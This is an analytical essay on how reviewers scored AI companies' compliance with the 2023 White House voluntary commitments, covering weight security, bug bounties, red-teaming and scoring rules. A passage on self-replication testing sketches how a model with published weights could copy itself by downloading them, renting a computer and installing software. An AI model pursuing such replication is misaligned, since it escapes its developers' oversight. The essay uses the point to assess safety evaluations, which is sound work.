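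*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third round of a study that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, provides stronger evidence that disclosure is possible. It found that 8 of 13 developers described measures against the theft or unauthorised release of their main model's weights. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security. That seems right for a statement such as "we encrypt the weights and review access every month", but it is less clear for a full account of how a company monitors its staff, which the indicator for weight protection does not require.

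Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they may have had little to disclose. Palantir's silence about protecting its own frontier weights, for example, may reflect a lack of such weights rather than secrecy or neglect. Before drawing any conclusion, a reviewer should ask whether the company had unreleased weights within scope. If it had none, "not applicable" is a better entry than 0 or 1.

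Companies that publish their weights are an intermediate case. Meta and IBM let outsiders download their main models, so they have little to say about guarding those weights after release. They still have to protect the weights before release, because a thief who takes an unfinished model may get a version without its safety training. But a company that plans to publish its weights has less reason to advertise how well it guards them until then, so its silence is weaker evidence.

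### From "no evidence found" to "not honoured"

When people repeat a finding about documents, they easily turn it into a finding about conduct. Wang and colleagues carefully define a score of 0 as a statement about what their search found, but their wording is looser elsewhere in the paper. They refer to "systemically poor performance" on weight security in the abstract, and note in the results section that no company had a perfect score "despite making these commitments to the White House over a year ago". Both phrases suggest that the companies failed to act, which the scores don't establish.

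Wan and colleagues, who include two of the scoring study's four researchers, shortened the finding further, writing in their summary that 11 of the 16 companies "made no information public" about weight security. A score of 0 doesn't mean that either, because Meta, one of the eleven, had publicly stated its plan for an insider-threat programme.

Even researchers who know the method well can confuse a lack of public evidence with a broken promise, so a journalist on a deadline can too. A headline saying that eleven companies had not honoured their promise to protect model weights would make that mistake. The overall average of 52 per cent is also easy to misread. It means that, for an average company, the search found enough evidence on about half of the indicators, not that the companies kept about half of their promises.

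A journalist could accurately write, "Researchers found no adequate public evidence that eleven of the sixteen companies protect their model weights as promised," and add that the companies had not promised to publish such evidence. The story would still be worth printing, because the public cannot tell whether some of the world's most valuable and potentially dangerous software is properly guarded.

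For the sixth commitment the blunter headline can be correct, because there a missing report is itself a breach.

### Asking the companies first

Reviewers can make a company's silence more informative by asking the company about what it hasn't disclosed. Wang and colleagues describe gathering evidence in three stages, none of which involved asking the companies. They collected each company's main documents, ran a standard AI-assisted search for every company and indicator, and compiled the results.

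The Foundation Model Transparency Index has assessed companies both with and without submissions from them, so its three rounds give some idea of how asking companies for information affects what they disclose.

| Round | How the team gathered evidence | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The team searched public sources, then let companies dispute their scores | 10 | 37 |
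| May 2024 | Companies submitted reports answering each question | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team prepared reports on six others | 13 | 41 |

The team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, so the 21-point rise cannot come from easier questions. Some of it may reflect a different group of companies or real changes in what they did. But Wan and colleagues credit much of the improvement to new disclosures, which companies made on 16.6 indicators on average in 2024. Several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. They had been silent on a subject where they had nothing to report, and the same may be true of Palantir and its model weights.

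The fall to 41 in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team replaced or rewrote 91 of the 100 questions and scored several companies for the first time. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some of them did stop disclosing information. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but gave no answer for its o3 model in 2025. OpenAI must have used computing power to train o3, so the missing answer shows only that it didn't disclose the supplier.

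In the 2025 round of the Index, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the team prepared. The companies that wrote their own were IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) from Stanford CRFM, the university research centre that houses the Index. They chose to take part, so they may already have been more open than the rest. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators for which any disclosure would necessarily be public, such as whether a company had released its model's weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others 3.5. This difference is much smaller than the twofold gap in overall scores, so self-selection probably explains only part of that gap.

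The change in scores after the team sent all 13 companies their draft results is a better test of the effect of asking. On average, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A few changes came from the team making its scoring more consistent, but most were responses to what companies told it. Because this comparison uses the same companies and the same questions, neither self-selection nor the new indicators can explain the rise. If asking had the same effect in the scoring study, the average signatory would have gained about 3 of its 30 indicators. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different questions.

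Some of the missing information was already public. For the six companies that submitted no report, the team compared its own search with an AI agent's. The agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the humans found information that the agent had missed on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check its results. The extra information would not always have changed a score, but a failure to find information often reflects the limits of the search more than what the company has disclosed.

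### What the answers on weight security add

Wan and colleagues contrast the 8 of 13 developers that described how they secure model weights with the 11 of 16 signatories that scored 0 in the earlier study. They attribute the more positive result to new disclosures that the Index led some companies to make. Only six of the White House signatories were among the 13 developers, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the signatories than it seems. Of the eleven that scored 0, the Index included only IBM and Meta.

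IBM answered the question in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, saying that it trains its Granite models on an internal supercomputer with access controls, then stores the finished weights under further controls until it publishes them. This does not establish that IBM limits access to staff who need it, as the third commitment requires, that it has an insider-threat programme, or that the same controls existed at the end of 2024. But IBM readily described its security once asked, so it seems more likely that it was silent earlier because it had no occasion to describe its controls than because it had none. Inflection, another of the eleven, had likewise described its encryption and access limits to the Brennan Center in January 2025.

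Meta submitted a report but did not answer the question about measures against theft of its model weights, which Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records as "Not disclosed". Silence after a direct question is stronger evidence of non-compliance than silence when nobody has asked. To continue the invented example, suppose that 30 per cent of companies with an insider-threat programme would mention it unprompted, but 70 per cent would mention it when asked. Silence after a direct question would then lower the belief in compliance from 60 per cent to about 32 per cent, instead of 52 per cent.

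That may be too harsh for Meta. The company also left blank such harmless questions as which channels it uses to distribute its model, so it may have put little effort into the whole report. And because the Index gives points for disclosure, not for good security, Meta could have earned the point even by admitting that it had no security measures. Meta's later *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a newer model, includes a section on the company's weight security practices. That is a reason to reopen the question, though those practices may not have been in place for earlier models.

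Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI answered only by pointing to an existing blog post about secure infrastructure. Some of the eight positive results therefore reflect information that a good search could have found without asking anyone.

A company's refusal to take part is weaker evidence of inaction than an unanswered question. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to join the 2025 Index, and Stability AI did not respond. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Microsoft had one of the highest scores for weight security in Wang and colleagues' study, so its refusal did not mean that it had nothing to report.

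A reviewer of the White House commitments could get much better evidence by sending each company a few narrow questions, such as "On 31 December 2024, did you have an insider-threat programme that covered unreleased model weights?" A company can answer yes or no without helping anyone steal the weights. The reviewer should publish the question, the date and any reply, including a refusal and the reason for it. If the company doesn't reply, readers will know that it was asked.

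## How scoring rules turn the same evidence into different results

After collecting the evidence, a reviewer must decide what counts, how to group it, and what to do when a promise doesn't apply to a company. Wang and colleagues published a score and a reason for every company on every indicator, so anyone can change one of their rules, keep the evidence the same, and see which results change. Some changes barely affect the overall scores, while others lower a company's score by ten points or change the order of the top companies. The recalculations below use their published scores, mostly from the second version of the paper, but are not theirs unless noted.

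### From eight promises to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues cut the commitments into short excerpts and turned each excerpt into an indicator, so commitments whose paragraphs list many things got more indicators than those with short paragraphs.

| Commitment | Indicators | Share of overall score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 10% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 13% | 53% |
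| Model-weight security | 3 | 10% | 17% or 23% |
| Bounties | 2 | 7% | 34% |
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 13% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 23% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 13% | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 10% | 35% |

(The paper contains two averages for weight security, for reasons explained at the end.)

They then wrote a criterion for each indicator, stating what a company's documents had to show. This took a lot of judgement. For external red-teaming, the July text mentions "independent domain experts" and a detailed regime. The criterion requires an organised exercise devoted solely to external red-teaming and a description of what the testers did, and it excludes bug bounties.

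The researchers developed the criteria as they scored, refining them when two scorers disagreed. This was practical because nobody can predict every kind of document sixteen companies will produce, but it meant the researchers had already seen some of the evidence when they finalized the criteria. A stricter design would freeze the criteria and then have new people score everything again.

For the automated part of the search, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, what each company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, then read the documents it linked to. A question worded like that finds evidence in a company's favour and is unlikely to turn up evidence against it. The search period also includes the first half of 2023, before any company had signed, so a score of 1 doesn't show that the commitments changed what the company did.

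Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. When their scores differed, all four authors discussed the pair until they agreed.

### The 117 disagreements

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 per cent. They disagreed on the other 117, an average of about seven of the 30 indicators per company.

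Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, two people will often agree by chance. About 53 per cent of the final scores were 1s, and two scorers who gave 1s at random at that rate would agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa here is about 0.5, which researchers usually describe as moderate. This is an estimate, because the paper doesn't report how often each scorer gave a 1.

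The researchers say the ambiguous wording, and uncertainty about how it applied to each company, were a core source of the disagreements. They also mention that some companies documented their practices in much more detail than others. They give only the total, so readers can't tell whether the 117 cases are concentrated on phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams" or spread across the whole list. The two reviewers were on the same team and worked from the same excerpts, so reviewers who had never met would probably disagree more often.

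Discussion produced a single score for each pair but didn't make the standards fully consistent. To pass on reporting limitations, a company had to document limitations specific to its own model. Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports, and Google passed with a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI's system card for o1 described a number of safety challenges. OpenAI still failed because the card didn't describe the model's limitations comprehensively, though the written criterion doesn't require a comprehensive description.

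### The main results

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was 53. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but none received credit for helping citizens understand the technology. The researchers gave OpenAI no point for the $2 million AI education fund it had launched with Microsoft, because they understood the fund to cover what AI can do but not its nature, limitations or impact.

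The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September.

The scoring rules account for a little of the Forum members' lead. The researchers gave them two points for belonging to the Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, the members average 73 per cent and the other companies 42 per cent, which shrinks the gap from 34 percentage points to about 31.

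### One bounty programme or two

The fourth commitment lets companies either set up new bounties or extend existing ones. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did only one scored 50 per cent on the commitment.

Adobe and Google lost a point because they had extended an existing programme instead of creating one. Inflection set up a small pilot bounty but lost the other point because it had no existing programme to extend. All three scored 50 per cent, as did Amazon and Meta. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100 per cent, and the remaining eight companies scored 0, which gives an average of 34 per cent.

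If either option is enough, the five companies with half marks move up to full marks and the average becomes 50 per cent. This rule fits the word "or" better. Recording the two options separately has some value, since bounties for unsafe model behaviour and for software flaws can catch different problems. But doing both is more than the companies promised, so a company that does only one should not lose marks in a study of compliance.

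In practice, there is also little difference between one programme and two. OpenAI and Anthropic each got both points on the basis of a single company document. Anthropic got one point for running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems and the other for expanding it to cover jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a model's safeguards.

Merging the two indicators leaves 29 in total. Each company now has 23 points, so Google's overall score rises from 77 to 79 per cent and Anthropic's falls from 80 to 79. Anthropic had led by three percentage points only because Google did not create its bounty from scratch.

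### Points for promises that don't apply

The fifth commitment, on marking AI-made sound and images, has by far the highest average, at 92 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that many companies satisfied it "vacuously", because they made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 per cent.

Another option is to leave out indicators that don't apply and calculate the percentage from the rest. This requires checking each company's table, because two companies with the same total can have very different kinds of points.

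| Company | Points for marking content | Published score | Score without automatic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 automatic | 24 of 30 (80%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| Amazon | 1 automatic, 3 earned | 20 of 30 (67%) | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| IBM | 4 automatic | 16 of 30 (53%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Cohere | 4 automatic | 13 of 30 (43%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |
| Inflection | 4 automatic | 11 of 30 (37%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
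| Scale AI | 4 automatic | 11 of 30 (37%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Adobe | 4 earned | 11 of 30 (37%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Stability AI | 3 earned, 1 missed | 11 of 30 (37%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

The last four companies tie in the published results. Adobe and Stability AI earned their points by attaching records of origin to content and working on industry standards, while Inflection and Scale AI received theirs automatically because they don't make audio or visual content. Without those automatic points, the two pairs are ten percentage points apart.

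Automatic credit has a sensible basis, since a company can't break a promise to label images it doesn't make. But a full mark looks like an achievement, and the rule disadvantages companies that make more kinds of product. Apple has image models and scored 0 on all four indicators, for an overall score of 4 out of 30. If it had made only text models and changed nothing else, it would have scored 8.

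One of the four automatic points is harder to defend than the others because the pledge it covers, to work "as appropriate" on an industry framework for identifying AI-made content, doesn't depend on what a company's own models produce. A text-only company could reasonably argue that such work is not appropriate for its business, but a reviewer should assess that argument instead of assuming it holds.

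Palantir gained the most from automatic credit, which accounts for half of its 14 points. In the detailed tables, it receives the four points for marking content and another three for weight security, because the researchers did not know of any frontier models it was developing. Removing these seven points from both its score and the total available lowers its result from 47 per cent (14 of 30) to 30 per cent (7 of 23).

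### Counting commitments equally

The overall score gives every indicator the same weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as bounties, with two. Nothing in the commitments suggests that reporting matters that much more. The number of indicators mostly reflects how the drafters wrote each paragraph and how the researchers divided it into indicators. For example, the researchers split reporting "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" into two indicators.

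Suppose each commitment counts for one eighth of the score instead. Wang and colleagues print these averages at the bottom of one of their tables:

| Company | Indicators weighted equally | Commitments weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% |
| All sixteen companies | 53% | 49% |

Microsoft overtakes Google under the second method, although no indicator score changes. Google has one more point than Microsoft on each of red-teaming, public reporting and research on societal risks, while Microsoft has one more on each of weight security and bounties. Google therefore leads by one point when all points count equally. But under the second method, Microsoft's extra bounty point is worth about 6 per cent of the total because it makes up half of a commitment, while Google's extra reporting point is worth less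 than 2 per cent.

Microsoft's lead therefore depends on the same disputed bounty point. If either kind of bounty is enough and the commitments count equally, Google scores 78 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (77) and Microsoft (74). A reader shouldn't conclude much from the order of these three companies. OpenAI stays first and Apple stays last under all these rules.

Giving the eight commitments equal weight isn't neutral either, because it makes one bounty indicator count as much as three and a half reporting indicators. That is hard to justify for companies whose models could help someone build a weapon. A reviewer could avoid the problem by publishing a separate result for each commitment and no total.

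### One model for each company

Wang and colleagues chose o1 as the flagship for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, Llama 3.3 for Meta and the small model Phi-4 for Microsoft. They chose products for Palantir (AIP) and Scale AI (Donovan) because those companies generally don't build models.

Assessing one model per company kept the work manageable, but a good report on one model can't show that a company published reports for all its significant releases. The choice of flagship can also be debatable. The paper lists Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 well before the end of 2024. The label may just be imprecise, since the table for Google cites a Gemini report from 2024.

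The researchers also applied the rule more strictly to some indicators than to others. Amazon got no credit for an insider-threat programme because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship. But it got a point for internal red-teaming based on evidence about its AI systems in general that mentions Titan, an earlier family of models.

The scoring rules have the largest effect on external red-teaming. Cohere and Stability AI each earned the point by taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event. Their flagships, Command R+ and Stable Diffusion 3.5, came out in 2024, so nobody could have tested them there. IBM hired an outside company to test its flagship, Granite, but scored 0 because it did not explain how the testing worked. If the rules required evidence about the flagship, Cohere would fall from 43 to 40 per cent and Stability AI from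 37 to 33. IBM would still score 0 unless the researchers also relaxed the requirement for detail.

### Credit for joining, and credit despite contrary conduct

All sixteen companies received an information-sharing point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. The point is sound because the underlying sentence is about joining a forum to develop shared standards and best practices. Wang and colleagues did not treat membership as proof that anyone shared anything, and gave no further points for it under sharing with governments or sharing information on risks.

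The label "information sharing" is misleading because six companies (Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia and Palantir) score 25 per cent solely because of the consortium. Someone reading only that figure would assume they had shared a little information, but the study found no evidence that they had shared any. Leaving out the consortium point, which every company received, lowers the average for the commitment from 53 to 38 per cent.

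Membership of other groups was scored less consistently. IBM got the point for sharing information with companies, and the only reason in its table is that it belonged to the AI Alliance. Membership of the Partnership on AI did not earn Inflection the point, because it did not appear to involve private exchanges of information. The criterion requires non-public information in both cases, so IBM's entry needs more explanation.

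The researchers gave Meta a point for protecting children despite the company's end-to-end encryption. They say they credit constructive steps regardless of contrary conduct to keep a consistent baseline. If contrary conduct cancelled the point, Meta would drop from 67 to 63 per cent and fall behind Amazon.

That alternative would be difficult to apply, though it looks tougher. Encryption makes abuse harder to detect but protects private messages, and the companies promised in the same sentence to protect children and advance privacy. A reviewer would have to decide how much of one promise a company may give up for the other, which the commitments do not address. The reviewer would also need to look equally hard for harmful conduct at all sixteen companies, which is difficult because Meta gets far more scrutiny than Cohere. Crediting the step and recording the objection beside it is the better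 rule, as long as nobody reads the point as a finding that Meta protects children well overall.

### Apple's five months

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Apple had less time than the other signatories before the cut-off, but they scored it the same way. Some of its zeros are for work it may not have finished. For instance, Apple said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, and the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

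The short period is only a partial excuse for Apple. Companies could earn points for anything they had done since January 2023, even before they signed, so Apple had as long as the others to earn points. It was also the only company without a point for stating which uses of its models were inappropriate, and it could have written that statement in less than five months.

Leaving Apple out raises the average to 56 per cent. A fairer comparison would score Apple again in November 2025, when it had been a signatory for as long as the companies that joined in September 2023 had been at the original cut-off. Until someone does that, Apple's 13 per cent is better reported in a footnote than ranked last.

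### Differences between versions of the paper

Wang and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 11 August 2025 and a revision on 24 September. The average score is 52 per cent in the first version and 53 per cent in the revision. In a shorter version, published in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, the average is 54 per cent in the abstract and 53.3 per cent in the results.

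The change from 52 to 53 per cent comes from five points. The company totals in the chart of individual scores add up to 251 of 480 in the first version and 256 in the second. Palantir gained three of the points, and Salesforce and Scale AI gained one each. But the second version's written list of results still gives Palantir and Scale AI their old scores of 37 per cent, while its chart gives them 47 and 40. The chart also includes a point for Scale AI sharing information with other companies that is missing from Scale AI's own table.

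Palantir's three points also explain the conflicting averages for weight security. In the abstract of the second version, the average is 17 per cent and eleven companies score 0. In the results, the average is 22.9 per cent, eleven companies again score 0, and the highest score is 66.7 per cent. The three figures in the results can't all be right, because even if the other five companies all scored 66.7 per cent, the average for the sixteen would be only 20.8 per cent.

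The two averages correspond to two ways of scoring Palantir:

| Palantir's weight-security score | Companies with 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 16.7% |
| 100%, because it develops no frontier models | 10 | 22.9% |
| Not applicable | 10 | 17.8% (15 companies) |

The third row is the most informative because it doesn't treat Palantir as either the worst company or the best. It also shows that the average for weight security is low however a reviewer treats Palantir.

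Other discrepancies are harder to trace. The first version's text and figures disagree on the scores of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The first version's table gives Salesforce a point for empowering its trust and safety team because it had funded staff to work on trust and responsible AI. The second version's table lists the same fact with the opposite score. It is unclear from the scores alone whether this change reflects a new judgement or an editing mistake. The first table may have been out of date from the start, because it gives Salesforce 16 points while the chart in the same version gives it only 14.

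A single document from the study gives Palantir's score as both 37 per cent and 47 per cent. Anyone quoting a score from the study should therefore name the version and check the company's table as well as the total.

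## Why reviewers disagreed about the same companies

Two news outlets reviewed the commitments in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, and Wang and colleagues later scored all sixteen signatories on evidence gathered by the end of that year. Their verdicts on the same company sometimes conflict. For example, one of the outlets listed OpenAI's bug bounty among the companies' failures, while Wang and colleagues gave it full marks. Reviewers can disagree because they interpret the clause differently, set different standards for compliance, accept different evidence, or review the companies at different times.

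### What each review asked

For the MIT Technology Review article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, Heikkilä (2024) asked the first seven signatories how they had addressed each commitment. All except Inflection replied, and outside researchers added comments. The question in the title is about change rather than compliance.

Transformer asked whether the companies had kept their promises. It relied mainly on Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, and also used press reports and a reply from Meta. Stein-Perlman judged both technical compliance and the quality of implementation, finding that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments but often implementing them weakly. A post on AI Lab Watch argues that companies should show that they are doing what they announced, and asks readers to point out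 missing commitments relevant to AI safety and extreme risks. Someone with those priorities will naturally criticise a bounty that ignores dangerous misuse, even if it fits the wording of the commitment.

| Review | Question | Evidence accepted | Date | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heikkilä | What has changed in a year? | Six companies' replies, with expert comment | 22 July 2024 | The judgement of the journalist and the experts |
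| Transformer | Have the companies kept their promises? | An outside assessor's findings, press reports, a company reply | July 2024 | The wording, and separately whether the work is any good |
| Wang and colleagues | Do public documents show that each part was done? | Almost entirely the companies' own disclosures | Up to 31 December 2024 | A written criterion for each of 30 indicators |

Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's. In their summary, Heikkilä found evidence of technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting of weaknesses and public reporting.

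Their own scores for the six companies that replied to Heikkilä fit that summary poorly. Those companies average 83 per cent on information sharing, 81 per cent on public reporting and 75 per cent on bounties, but only 67 per cent on red-teaming. Marking AI-made content, at 100 per cent, is the only technical measure in the summary that scores higher than the first three.

Much of the disagreement came from reviewers using different standards. Each of the six companies got three of the four information-sharing points just for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, whereas the red-teaming points required a description of the testing and the risks it covered. A reviewer who wanted evidence that one company had actually warned another would have given much less credit for information sharing.

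Timing explains a smaller part of the disagreement. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the fourth information-sharing point through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The institute announced those agreements in August 2024, so neither July review could have counted them.

### What the bug bounties covered

Stein-Perlman objected to OpenAI's bounty and told Transformer that the bounties from Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but left out important safety problems, such as jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. The table compares this account with the reasons Wang and colleagues recorded.

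| Company | Stein-Perlman, July 2024 | Wang and colleagues' recorded reason | Date of their source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excludes issues with its models | Launched a bounty and expanded it to include model issues | 2023 |
| Google | Fits the wording but omits jailbreaks and misuse | Expanded its bounty to reward attacks specific to generative AI | 2023 |
| Microsoft | Fits the wording but omits jailbreaks and misuse | Launched an AI bounty, and created one for its Copilot assistant | 2023 and 2025 |
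| Meta | Fits the wording but omits jailbreaks and misuse | Covers privacy and security issues, including in its language models | Undated |

The two accounts of Google and Meta are compatible. A company can pay someone who makes a chatbot leak private data and pay nothing to someone who persuades it to explain how to make a poison. Stein-Perlman and the researchers both accepted that these programmes fit the wording, and Google and Meta scored only half marks because the researchers counted new and existing programmes separately. Unlike the researchers, Stein-Perlman also asked whether the programmes covered the failures that matter most.

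An earlier review was even more favourable to Google. In *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting going?*, Adam Jones examined companies' reporting channels as of February 2024 and tested them by sending in reports. Google got a perfect score, and Jones praised it for paying for "model vulnerabilities", which Jones defined broadly to include jailbreaks, privacy attacks, bias and general performance problems. A programme that paid for some of these but not for jailbreaks would fit both Jones's description and Stein-Perlman's, so Google need not have narrowed its bounty between February and July.

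Microsoft's full marks are less well supported. To earn the point for a new bounty, a company had to reward reports of "model vulnerabilities and safety issues". If Microsoft's bounty excluded jailbreaks and misuse, as Stein-Perlman said, it is hard to see which safety issues it covered. The researchers also cite a web page for the Copilot bounty that they list as accessed in May 2025, almost five months after their cut-off. The programme may well have existed earlier, but the page is weak evidence of what its rules covered in December.

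The disagreement about OpenAI is about facts. The researchers' only source for both of OpenAI's bounty points is the company's 2023 announcement of the programme, which is older than Stein-Perlman's criticism and so does not show that OpenAI widened the bounty after July 2024. OpenAI may have covered model issues at first and then dropped them, or widened the rules late in 2024 without the researchers citing the right page. Otherwise, one of the reviewers misread the rules. Stein-Perlman's account has the advantage of addressing the rules in force when it was made, so the study's second point for OpenAI needs better support.

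Even if Stein-Perlman was right about the bounty's rules, OpenAI did not necessarily break its promise, because a programme that covers only ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT satisfies the literal wording of the clause. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that a bounty which excludes many model issues "arguably complies", yet gave OpenAI's programme as an example of failure. These positions are consistent only if excluding every model issue breaks the promise and excluding many does not. That distinction is reasonable, since a bounty that pays for no model failures is just an ordinary software bounty, but it is not in the clause.

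### A good mailbox and a private bounty

Nvidia also got a perfect score from Jones, who found its contact point for model vulnerabilities exceptionally clear and easy to use. Wang and colleagues gave it 0 on both bounty indicators because they found no relevant evidence. The reviewers were measuring different things, because Jones was also checking companies' promises to the British government about having a working way to receive reports, while the White House clause is about giving people an incentive to submit them.

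Wang and colleagues have the better argument about the White House wording, because the clause lists bounties, contests and prizes, and a well-run mailbox is none of these. But Jones's test produced evidence that the other reviews lack. A company can advertise a generous bounty and then ignore the people who write in, and a reviewer who only reads the rules won't find out. According to Jones, a company that only listed an email address and answered queries would have scored 17 out of 20, enough for the top five.

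Cohere's result depended on how much it said about its private programme. Jones gave its reporting process 12 out of 20, one point less than Anthropic's. Wang and colleagues found that Cohere ran an invitation-only bounty but gave it no point, because they had too little information to judge what the programme did. They credited Anthropic's invitation-only bounty and Inflection's closed pilot, so a private programme could still earn the point. Cohere could probably have earned it by publishing a paragraph about who could take part and what participants were looking for.

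### Tests for self-replication

The July text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, lists self-replication among the risks that red-teaming must cover. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous hacking instead.

Meta's answer has some merit. The companies promised "significant attention" to self-replication without committing to a particular test. If a model can't complete the early steps of copying itself to another computer, testing the whole sequence may add little.

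The structure of the list is a strong objection to counting a hacking test as a test of self-replication. Cyber capabilities have their own entry, so if a hacking test were enough for both, the entry on self-replication would add very little. Hacking tests are a particularly poor substitute in Meta's case because Meta publishes its model weights. A model whose weights are secret might have to break into its developer's systems to get a copy of itself, but a published model could download one. It would then need to rent a computer and install the software, which takes planning and money more than hacking skill. Meta's cyber tests therefore seem insufficient on the better reading, assuming the commitment covered the model.

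Wang and colleagues reached a similar result without Meta's explanation, which their rules excluded because it appeared in the press. They found no evidence that Meta red-teamed for self-replication or for the effects of tool use. They relied on a Meta document from 2023, although they were scoring Llama 3.3, which came out in December 2024. Transformer's evidence is stronger here because it is more recent and includes a direct admission from the company.

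The evidence about Microsoft is weaker. Stein-Perlman said only that Microsoft did not appear to test for self-replication. Wang and colleagues withheld the point because PyRIT, Microsoft's published red-teaming framework, did not include the risk. But Microsoft's testers could also have used other methods, so the omission does not establish that nobody ran the test. The finding for Microsoft should be undetermined.

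### Amazon and Anthropic on the listed risks

Amazon failed the study's indicator for covering all the listed risks. It had described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but the study found no evidence of tests for self-replication or for the effects of system interaction and tool use.

Anthropic passed, and the recorded reason is that it described red-teaming on national security, weapons, and trust and safety. That list includes neither of the two areas that Amazon lost the point for.

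Another row of Anthropic's table, on public reporting, fills part of the gap. There the researchers credited Anthropic with publishing evaluation results on "autonomous replication" and cybersecurity. But using those results here would mean counting evaluations as red-teaming, which the researchers had refused to do for IBM. IBM's technical report described evaluations for many risk areas, and they replied that these did not amount to a detailed red-teaming regime with full coverage.

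Anthropic received this point, but none of the recorded reasons mentions tool use. Google lost the same point solely because its red-teaming did not cover system interaction and tool use, though it covered a broad range of other risks. Anthropic's documents may well describe such tests, in which case the pass is right and the explanation is incomplete. If they don't, Anthropic would lose the point under a consistent standard and tie with Google at 23 of 30.

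### What more disclosure would settle

| Disagreement | Main cause | Would more disclosure settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI's bounty covered model issues | Evidence, and possibly date | Yes, with dated copies of the rules |
| Whether a bounty without jailbreaks is good enough | Standard | No |
| Whether Nvidia's contact point helps it meet the bounty clause | Reading | No |
| Whether Cohere's private bounty counts | Evidence | Probably |
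| Whether Meta's cyber tests cover self-replication | Reading | Only in part |
| Whether Microsoft tested for self-replication | Evidence | Yes |
| Whether Anthropic met the standard that Amazon failed | Standard, applied unevenly | Perhaps, but the researchers should recheck their sources first |
| Whether OpenAI and Anthropic had a channel to the government | Date | Already settled by the August 2024 agreements |

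Disclosure would only partly settle Meta's case. If Meta published its cyber tests, outsiders could see whether the tests included steps such as renting a server or installing a model. But they would still have to decide whether testing some of the steps amounts to "significant attention" to the whole process.

The reviewers agree on what the Google, Microsoft and Meta programmes left out, so complete disclosure would not settle their argument over jailbreaks. Industry practice offers little help. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that companies differ significantly in whether and how they acknowledge weaknesses specific to AI. Adam Gleave, who leads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, finds in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies often explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels. Gleave adds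 that companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the problems are, so a tester and a developer looking at the same jailbreak may disagree about whether it matters.

Reviewers can make a disagreement about standards less confusing by giving two answers, as Stein-Perlman did for Google, Microsoft and Meta. Google's bounty, for example, fits the wording of the fourth commitment but left out some of the most dangerous things a model can do. Readers can use the first answer to judge whether Google kept its promise and the second to judge whether the bounty would catch a serious failure.

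## How later rules replaced the vague terms, and what remained disputable

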